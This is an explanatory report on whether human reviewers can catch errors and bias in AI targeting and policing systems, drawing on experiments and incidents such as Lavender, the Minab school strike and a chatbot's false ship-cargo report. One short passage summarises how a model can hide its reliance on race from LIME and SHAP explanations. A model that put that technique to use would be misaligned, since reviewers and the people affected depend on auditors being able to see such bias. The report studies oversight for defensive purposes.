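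A sound test result may no longer hold once the enemy adapts. Suppose a system flags 80% of military vehicles and 4% of civilian ones in an area with 50 military and 950 civilian vehicles. It flags 40 military vehicles and 38 civilian ones. The enemy then learns to disguise its vehicles, and the system detects only 20% of them. It now flags 10 military vehicles and the same 38 civilian ones, so the civilian share of its flags rises from 49% to 79%. The false positive rate is still 4%, so a reviewer who monitored only that rate would miss the change.

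## Can explanations help people notice bias?

A statistical audit compares a system's output with known answers, which reviewers of military systems often lack. Explanations seem to avoid this problem. If an explanation shows that a targeting system responds to a person's clothing, a reviewer can object without knowing who the person was.

Explanations can help specialist reviewers test a suspicion of bias they already have, but the evidence that explanations help officers is much weaker. Reviewers would use them to look for a pattern across hundreds of outputs, whereas an officer would use one to judge whether a single recommendation is unfair.

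### Finding a cue nobody suspects

Models often learn shortcuts. If most of the enemy trucks in a set of training images stood beside sandbags, a model may learn to rely on the sandbags, and later label a farmer's truck as military because it is parked beside a sandbag flood barrier. Researchers call a feature like the sandbags a spurious cue.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on cues like this. For one model, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Adding the tag to other X-rays then changed the model's answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

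The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept tests, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. In a concept test, the reviewer supplies examples of a feature, and the method measures how much the model's answers depend on that feature.

Heat maps usually highlighted the tag if the image contained it. The researchers had trouble detecting the blurred background with either heat maps or concept tests, even when they were looking for it.

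Heat maps also raised false alarms. For photographs of dogs, the researchers compared each map with one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from the basic gradient method scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a sound model that ignored it, so a reviewer could easily have concluded that the sound model relied on the tag.

Gradient maps of the flawed and sound models were only weakly similar (0.37) on X-rays without the tag. A reviewer with both models might therefore have noticed a difference, but real reviewers rarely have a sound model for comparison. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

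Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before, and only some had received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
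|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and a concept test rejected the flawed model. Heat maps and concept tests made people without a warning more doubtful, but a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, would probably not stop an army from buying the system.

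A concept test, like a probe, requires the reviewer to think of the cue first. Sparse autoencoders could in theory reveal cues that nobody suspected, but the test by Korznikov and colleagues gives auditors little reason to rely on them yet. Comparing error rates can reveal a disparity whatever its cause, if the reviewer compares the right groups.

### Hiding bias on purpose

A developer may also want to conceal bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can rely on a protected attribute, such as race, while these two popular explanation methods attribute its output to harmless features. Both methods test a model on artificial variations of a case, so a developer can hide bias by building a model that treats those variations differently from real cases. *SHLIME* (2025) attempts to defend against this.

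Reviewers should therefore give little weight to a vendor's explanations. They need access to the model itself and should check its output on real cases.

### The Dutch police toolkit

The Dutch police's AI laboratory at Utrecht University developed Explabox, a free toolkit for examining models. *The Explabox* (2024) describes four steps. Suppose an analyst is reviewing software that sorts written crime reports into urgent and non-urgent:

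1. **Explore** the data. The analyst sees how many reports there are, how many carry each label and how long they are.
2. **Examine** performance. The toolkit calculates error rates and lets the analyst read the reports that the model got wrong.
3. **Explain** the model's behaviour. The analyst can look at typical reports and informative words for each label, then at single predictions, using LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals.
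4. **Expose** weaknesses. The analyst checks whether typing errors change the result, whether unusual characters crash the model, and whether it performs worse for some groups, such as people from a particular country.

The last step tests for bias most directly. The analyst could write "My neighbour threatened [name] with a knife", insert Dutch and Moroccan names, and see whether the urgency changes. Explanations from the third step can suggest what to vary. For example, if the word "mosque" often pushes reports towards "non-urgent", the analyst can replace it with "church".

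The toolkit's first release handles only text, so it can't examine face searches or object labels. *The Explabox* describes what the toolkit does but doesn't test whether it helps analysts find more bias. Swapping names also misses any bias that enters through other information.

### An explanation that leaves out ethnicity

Other information can act as a proxy for a protected attribute. Suppose software has no data on ethnicity but flags anyone who lives in a heavily patrolled district and has been stopped by police at least twice. The table shows 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups, none of whom will commit a crime.

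| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will not offend | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Live in the patrolled district | 600 | 100 |
| Live there and have at least two stops | 180 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 18% | 3% |

Within the district, police have stopped 30% of each group at least twice. The disparity comes entirely from where people live, but an innocent person in group A is still six times as likely to be flagged.

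For each flagged person, the screen shows "lives in the northern district; two previous stops". This explanation is faithful, true and easy to understand. It also looks neutral, because it would be the same for someone in group B. An officer would see the problem only if they knew that about 86% of the innocent people in that district (600 of 700) belong to group A.

The reverse mistake is also possible. If women reoffend less often than men with similar records, a risk score that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk. A score that uses sex may look discriminatory when an explanation lists it as a factor, even though using it makes the score more accurate for women. The presence or absence of a protected attribute in an explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether the system is fair.

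### Why a single case can't reveal the disparity

An officer considering one of the 180 innocent people flagged in group A sees the district and the stops. The screen would look the same if the software also flagged 18% of innocent people in group B. To notice the difference, the officer would have to know about the innocent people whom the software did not flag, 820 in group A and 970 in group B, and they never appear on the screen.

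Tracking whether flags prove correct would not be enough to reveal bias either. In the earlier example of software that predicts violence, an officer who followed up every flag would have found them equally reliable in both groups, even though the false positive rate was four times as high in one group as in the other.

*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with human decisions. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how they treat everyone else. A specialist can supply the missing comparison. With a sample of about 65 innocent people from each group, including those who weren't flagged, a reviewer would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 18% flagged in one group and 3% in the other.

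### What people do when they see a sensitive feature

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 online participants to decide whether short biographies described professors or teachers. An AI recommended an answer for each of 14 biographies and got eight right. Its six mistakes all matched stereotypes, as it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

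One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on gendered words such as "husband", and the third saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty". The highlights came from two different models, but the recommendations were identical.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rated fairness of the AI (1–5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

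In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations showed gendered words than when they showed job-related ones. They overrode right and wrong recommendations alike, so the explanations did not help them tell the two apart. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

Highlighting gendered words did make errors more equal between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. This highlighting halved the gap from 19.3 points to 9.7, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

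The gap can shrink without better judgement because half the women whom the AI labelled as teachers were professors. Overriding those labels at random corrects as many mistakes as it creates. Fewer female professors end up with the wrong label, which benefits them, but more female teachers do. The result also suggests that a vendor could make a biased system look fairer, and discourage officers from overriding it, by showing only neutral-looking reasons.

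Bias is harder to notice when it works through a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 people predict, with help from AI models, whether loan applicants would repay on time. The models were biased against women, either directly or through a proxy, attendance at a women's college. Explanations helped participants notice the bias when gender was listed, but not when only the college was listed.

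In both cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who did not. Their measured accuracy rose, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women were more often late, and accepting the model's bias therefore improved a participant's score.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. When participants also saw explanations, these disclosures helped them recognise the indirect bias and led them to approve more women. Without explanations, learning about both the bias and the colleges made participants see the model as less fair but did not clearly change their decisions. Participants could use this information only because somebody had already measured the bias.

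*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) also reports a benefit, in an experiment on parole decisions. The researchers simulated the AI and its explanations to control the size and direction of the bias, which they acknowledge limits how far the result applies to real systems.

People sometimes correct bias when they review recommendations in batches. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), AI recommendations to recruiters scored at most 0.70 on a measure of gender fairness, while the shortlists that recruiters made from them scored 0.79. Recruiters may have an advantage over an officer who handles one flag at a time, because they can compare several candidates.

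### Detecting unfairness as a signal

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory to people who look for wrong or unfair outputs. In that theory's terms, the gendered words in Schoeffer's experiment lowered people's threshold for objecting without raising their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell such outputs from sound ones.

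Detecting unfairness also requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose an officer objects to a flag on a man from group A in the district example. If fairness means treating people with the same address and record alike, the objection is a false alarm. If it means equal false positive rates across groups, the officer has a point, although nothing in this man's file shows it. Researchers can't score officers' objections, and officers can't learn from feedback, until someone chooses a standard.

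Even with a clear standard, other factors affect when people object. Jakob and colleagues taught participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then asked them to flag decisions that might be biased. Whether a decision fitted a familiar pattern of discrimination mainly changed how readily participants flagged it. Harm to the employee also greatly affected how readily they flagged a decision, but only slightly affected how well they could tell biased decisions from unbiased ones. The decisions came from human managers, but officers might likewise suspect bias in an AI recommendation when a case resembles a well-known injustice and miss it when the pattern is unfamiliar.

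*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people demanded less evidence when an AI gave them a recommendation, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that overseers must first be able to detect the relevant cues, which poor displays and lack of time can prevent. In the district example, more time wouldn't help because the relevant cue isn't in the file.

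### Who should look for what

According to *Better together*, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to recognise and respond to anomalies, which could include unfair outputs. But the EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that merely adding a human overseer is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

The evidence supports giving specialists the job of finding disparities. They can compare error rates across groups, then use explanations and concept tests to investigate the cause. They can also give officers specific findings, such as which district inflates the scores of which group. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) also proposes a monitor that alerts the user when an individual output may be unfair. The monitor's expected benefits still need testing with officers.

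An officer can know about a disparity without knowing which flags are wrong. In the violence example, the software flagged 210 people in group A who were later violent and 140 who were not. If officers rejected half of these flags at random, the false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but the share of violent people missed would rise from 30% to 65%. The police force should decide whether to accept such a trade-off, change the threshold or remove an input, rather than leave officers to improvise case by case.

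Officers are better placed to check the facts of a case, such as whether both stops happened and whether they involved the same man. They can also report mistakes that look odd. If several soldiers report that the system has labelled farm trucks beside flood barriers as military, a specialist can test whether it is relying on the barriers, a cue nobody had suspected.

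## What has happened when people had to check AI output in real operations?

A reviewer needs time and a source independent of the AI to check the facts behind a recommendation. Reports from Gaza, Iran, Birmingham and Baltimore County describe people who lacked one of these, or had both and didn't use them. Public inquiries and statements have established much of what happened in the police cases, but the military accounts rely largely on anonymous officials.

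### How long does a reviewer have?

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day and has 20 reviewers, who each work one 12-hour shift. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes for each recommendation, assuming they take no breaks and the recommendations arrive evenly.

| Situation | Minutes per recommendation |
|---|---|
| Recommendations arrive evenly | 14.4 |
| Two people must review each one | 7.2 |
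| 500 arrive within two hours, with 10 reviewers on duty | 2.4 |

In the last situation, the reviewers could still spend 14.4 minutes on each recommendation if they let a queue build up, but they would then need 12 hours to get through all 500. A commander who expects the targets to move won't wait that long.

A commentary in War on the Rocks gives a much lower figure, roughly 86 seconds per decision, for the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It divides the first 24 hours by the about 1,000 targets that American forces struck in that time. This would be right if one commander had approved every strike in turn around the clock, but several people can review targets at once, and planners choose many fixed targets well before a war starts.

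Whether 14 minutes or 86 seconds is enough depends on what the reviewer has to find out. Searching the internet for a school at a known address takes a minute or two, while confirming that a man belongs to an armed group could take days.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about review time concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with intelligence officers who had used it. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to make sure the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats +972's findings that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

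The Israeli military disputes this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true, because officers may not have carried out the independent examination that the rule requires. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own practice, not an average. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of when officers opened and approved each file and what else they opened in between.

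If the officer's description is accurate, the check could have caught very few mistakes. Suppose the system names 1,000 people and 100 of them are errors, ten because they are women. Confirming that each target is a man removes those ten, but 90 of the remaining 990 are still errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

A better explanation would not have helped much in 20 seconds either. An officer who read that a man had been in contact with militants would still have needed a separate source, and time to read it, to find out whether the contact meant anything.

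### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but weapons analysts identified the missile from its fragments, and a preliminary Pentagon inquiry concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible.

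The evidence that outdated intelligence led to the strike is fairly strong. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school's land was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings.

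One analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but the tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, after the playground had appeared, and the reviewers may have seen the decisive evidence without recognising it.

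The role of AI is much less clear. Central Command uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff find, rank and assign targets. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg the school was entered into Maven with its old military classification and was then among the targets recommended for the first day.

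These officials said some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI because they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

An earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reached a different conclusion. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the analysts who had built the target list over many years. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

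Both accounts could be true. People may have made the original mistake, and others may then have failed to look for it because they thought the software would. That failure would be an error of omission, like those of Skitka's students who stopped watching the gauges. It would also be a failure of what Lee and See call specificity, because Maven might deserve trust for combining data but not for checking whether the data are still true. The officials' account remains unproven because the Pentagon has not released its report.

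It is also unclear what Claude, the Anthropic language model that runs inside Maven, contributed. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. Neither describes what Claude did with the Minab site.

#### What the reviewers could have checked

Nobody has reported how long anyone spent on the school. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, but we can infer little from that about how long people spent checking them. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and would have sent it for automated image comparison if something seemed odd. It is not known whether anyone requested that comparison, or whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the underlying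 intelligence.

No one from the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams reviewed the site. These teams map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

As an illustration, suppose such a team had ten 12-hour days to screen 1,000 targets. Ten people dividing the work could have spent 72 minutes on each target. One person could have spent 7.2 minutes, enough to look up an address but not to study a neighbourhood. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

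A more detailed explanation of the recommendation might have made things worse. "Naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard, high priority" would have accurately explained why the site was on the list and sounded like a good reason to attack. Reviewers needed the date of that classification, the date of the latest image anyone had compared with it, and the 2019 note. The kill chain, the military's term for the steps between finding a target and striking it, traditionally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If all of them accept the same database entry, their agreement adds little because it rests on a single source.

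Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work says the functions have already caught some anomalies. Without knowing how many they missed, nobody can say how reassuring it should be that a target wasn't flagged. The functions also give staff more reason to expect a warning, and so less reason to check the intelligence themselves.

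#### The official findings so far

The only official findings published in full come from outside the United States. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the US had not taken every practical step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

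Officials say the Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intend to withhold it at least until after the elections. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the report's release.

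### The Chinese ship

The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed an incident during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials then examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

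Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out.

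No official account exists, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources said that the military had moved towards an interception, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

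Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has reported how the analyst judged the chatbot's answer or whether they tried to check it. The term is a worse fit for the officials who received the report, because they apparently didn't know at first that a machine had helped write it. They trusted a familiar format, much like the user in Jacovi and Miller's example who trusts a polished interface.

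Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

It might have helped if the report had quoted the line of the manifest that described the cargo and said that a chatbot had made the identification. The first official to read it could then have asked a specialist whether the item had anything to do with nuclear weapons. A fluent paragraph of reasons from the same chatbot would probably have made the official less likely to ask.

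The check worked, but only just in time, and nobody has explained what prompted it. It may have been a routine step before a dangerous operation, or one sceptical officer may have asked for it. One of CNN's sources said that false output like this was not an isolated problem in the intelligence agencies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Other false outputs may have been caught earlier or missed entirely.

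### A football match that never happened

In October 2025, officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, largely on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence had mentioned trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that was never played.

The chief constable at first told members of Parliament that the force had not used AI and that the mistake came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he corrected himself and said it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

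The Villa match was still weeks away, so the decision makers had time to check. Independent evidence was also easy to find, because any list of West Ham's fixtures would have exposed the mistake. A link to a report of the supposed match would have helped too, if somebody had opened it.

The invented match was only part of the problem. The chief inspector of constabulary, who reviews police forces in England and Wales, concluded that confirmation bias had affected how the force assessed and presented its intelligence. If officers were looking for reasons to keep the supporters out, they were least likely to check information that supported the ban, such as the invented match, and they might have given the same advice without it.

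### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Also in October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged security camera footage of a 16-year-old pupil who had been holding an empty crisp packet. The school district's safety staff looked at the alert and cancelled it after finding no gun.

The principal, not realising that they had cancelled it, contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police arrived, ordered the boy to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him.

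The human reviewers had therefore judged the image correctly and in good time, and a study of how well people judge such images would have counted the case as a success. The failure came afterwards, when the alert reached the principal but the cancellation did not. Explaining why the software had mistaken the packet for a gun would not have prevented this. The principal and the officers on their way needed to be told that the alert had been cancelled.

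### Does approval prove control?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The cases above support them to some extent. Defenders of military AI often point out that a person still approves each strike, but the approval would look the same in a log whether the officer had compared three satellite images or glanced at a name.

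The main reply is that faster processing can free people to use their judgement. The commentary in War on the Rocks takes this argument further. It accepts that existing reviews can't keep up with AI, but proposes using AI to improve them, for example by having a second system challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It also acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

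Whether reviewers have any time left for judgement depends heavily on how commanders use the time AI saves. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example have 14,400 minutes a day between them. Suppose that besides checking each target, they must now prepare it, which takes 90 minutes by hand or 5 minutes with AI.

| | Targets a day | Preparation per target | Time left to check each target |
|---|---|---|---|
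| By hand | 100 | 90 minutes | 54 minutes |
| With AI, same number of targets | 100 | 5 minutes | 139 minutes |
| With AI, ten times as many targets | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 9.4 minutes |

The same software can more than double the time for each check or cut it by over 80%. According to the officials, the campaign against Iran was closer to the last row. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

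A headquarters with 1,000 targets could also spend 5 minutes checking each of the 900 routine ones and 49 minutes checking each of the 100 most doubtful. That is sensible if staff can tell which targets are doubtful. But the Minab school had been listed in the database for years as a fixed military site, so it could easily have been classed as routine.

### The catches nobody reports

These incidents do not show how often review works, because journalists mostly hear about disasters, close calls and public embarrassments. They rarely hear about an analyst who finds a mistake in a list and deletes it, and they may never hear about a wrong strike that nobody investigates.

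Two armies can have the same number of public scandals even if one misses 100 times as many wrong recommendations as the other. Suppose each army receives 100,000 target recommendations, of which 2,000 are wrong. Reviewers miss 10 of the mistakes in the first army and 1,000 in the second. Journalists can visit only the area where the first army fights, so they might uncover three of the missed mistakes in each army.

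The amount of coverage is also a poor guide, because many of the articles about Minab repeat Bloomberg's interviews and many of those about the ship repeat CNN's. To estimate how well review works, an outsider would need to know how many wrong recommendations reviewers caught and how many they missed. The Israeli military has not published those figures for Lavender, and the American military has not published them for Maven.

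## Which training, procedures and rules make trust better founded?

An army or police force often can't change the software it has bought, but it can change when staff see the software's advice, how it trains them and which rules they follow. Experiments, mostly with students and online workers, give some support to a few procedures and one kind of training. The evidence for the rules is much weaker.

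### Thinking before accepting advice

A cognitive forcing procedure interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such procedures on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 75% of the meals.

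Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. These three forcing procedures gave similar results, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | The same, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
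| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answers when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, or about a third of a standard deviation. It also seems to have reduced accuracy by about 5 points when the AI's advice was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the two effects nearly cancelled out and overall accuracy barely changed.

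Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. At these rates, out of every 100 recommendations, people without forcing reject about 21 right ones and accept 16 wrong ones, while people with forcing reject 25 and accept 12. Both groups make 37 errors. If rejecting a right recommendation counts as one point of harm and accepting a wrong one counts as four, forcing lowers the total from 85 points to 73.

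Even with forcing, people did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI. They followed wrong advice on the complete decision, including the choice of the best substitute, 26% of the time, compared with 30% without forcing, and chance could explain that difference.

Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people disliked the designs that helped most, but the average differences in trust and in wish to use the system were small and not statistically significant. Participants rated their trust at 3.72 out of 5 with forcing and 3.91 without, and their wish to use the system at 3.62 and 3.78. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The stronger evidence is correlational, as people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

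They also conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy mental effort. That holds for the complete decision, but for the choice of ingredient, these people gained 21 points when the AI was wrong and the others gained 17. That small difference is little reason to reserve the procedure for people who enjoy mental effort.

A 30-second wait would take about 3% of the review time in a headquarters with 14.4 minutes per recommendation, and about 21% where reviewers have 2.4 minutes. Deciding before seeing the recommendation takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task unaided. It is also impossible when a system picks one name out of millions, since there is nothing to judge until the name appears. A reviewer could still read the evidence about that person before seeing the score.

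Deciding before seeing an AI's advice may also make experts stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first seems to have made them more reluctant to follow advice without making them better at judging it.

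### Challenges, questions and second reviewers

Intelligence services already use a form of structured challenge called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists rival explanations and compares each piece of evidence with all of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Analysts trained in it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. The study did not involve AI, but its results are a reason not to assume that a procedure works because it sounds rigorous.

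A system can also ask its user questions. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, found that 204 participants judged the logic of arguments more accurately when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated its reasons. The participants could judge the logic from the text alone, but an officer who is asked "Could this be a civilian truck?" needs access to evidence that could answer the question.

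A second reviewer helps most when they don't know what the first one decided. In the earlier face-search example, a search returned an average of 10 innocent candidates and 0.45 culprits, and an untrained reviewer accepted 19% of the innocent people and 70% of the culprits. If two reviewers judge independently and police pursue only candidates whom both accept, the averages fall to

10 × 0.19² = 0.36 innocent people and 0.45 × 0.70² = 0.22 culprits.

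The share of accepted candidates who are culprits rises from 14% to 38%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, the share stays at 14%.

Even 38% is optimistic, because a close look-alike tends to fool both reviewers. The second reviewer also misses about a third of the culprits the first one found.

### Practice with a system that fails

Telling people that a system can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that announced and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of the ten faults.

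In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the aid's second miss, the figures were similar, at 22% and 18%. By then the first group had experienced a miss too, so the benefit of the training seems to be that students experience their first miss where it does no harm.

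The lesson did not carry over to another kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, about equally in both groups. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the relevant readings, but a fifth had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong and did not believe what they saw.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. False diagnoses during training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that matters. For example, a targeting team that has practised only with mislabelled vehicles may still trust a database entry that is years out of date.

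These results come from 23 students, whose final test included only one false diagnosis. They cover a single day, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that failures affected people more strongly than seeing the aid work, which is some reason to expect practice to have an effect.

Trainers have to deliberately include cases that the system gets wrong, because trainees may not see any errors otherwise. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, someone who practises on 50 ordinary cases has a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.98⁵⁰). Trainers then have to tell trainees the real error rate, because people who have just watched the system fail ten times in an afternoon may otherwise reject good advice on duty.

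### Courses and feedback

In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, training specifically about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is a little too pessimistic if it means that training achieves nothing.

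The evidence that general education about AI helps is weaker. On a simple task, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. This is consistent with education helping, but people were not assigned to West Point at random, so something else may explain the difference. An academy could find out whether a course works by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a class, then testing everyone before the other half takes it.

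Feedback on officers' own decisions might help them learn which advice to reject. In the third Wharton experiment, people who received feedback and rewards rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. But feedback at work is usually one-sided. If police investigate only the face matches that an officer accepts, the officer hears about wrongly accepted matches but never about wrongly rejected ones. That could teach the officer to reject more matches without getting better at telling which are wrong.

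### American and British military rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic weapons testing and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. But the directive covers weapons, so it largely excludes software such as Maven, which recommends targets to a person.

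A 2021 Pentagon memo covers AI more broadly, and its six tenets include testing and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the tenets. The official who directed the review said that a memo is "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

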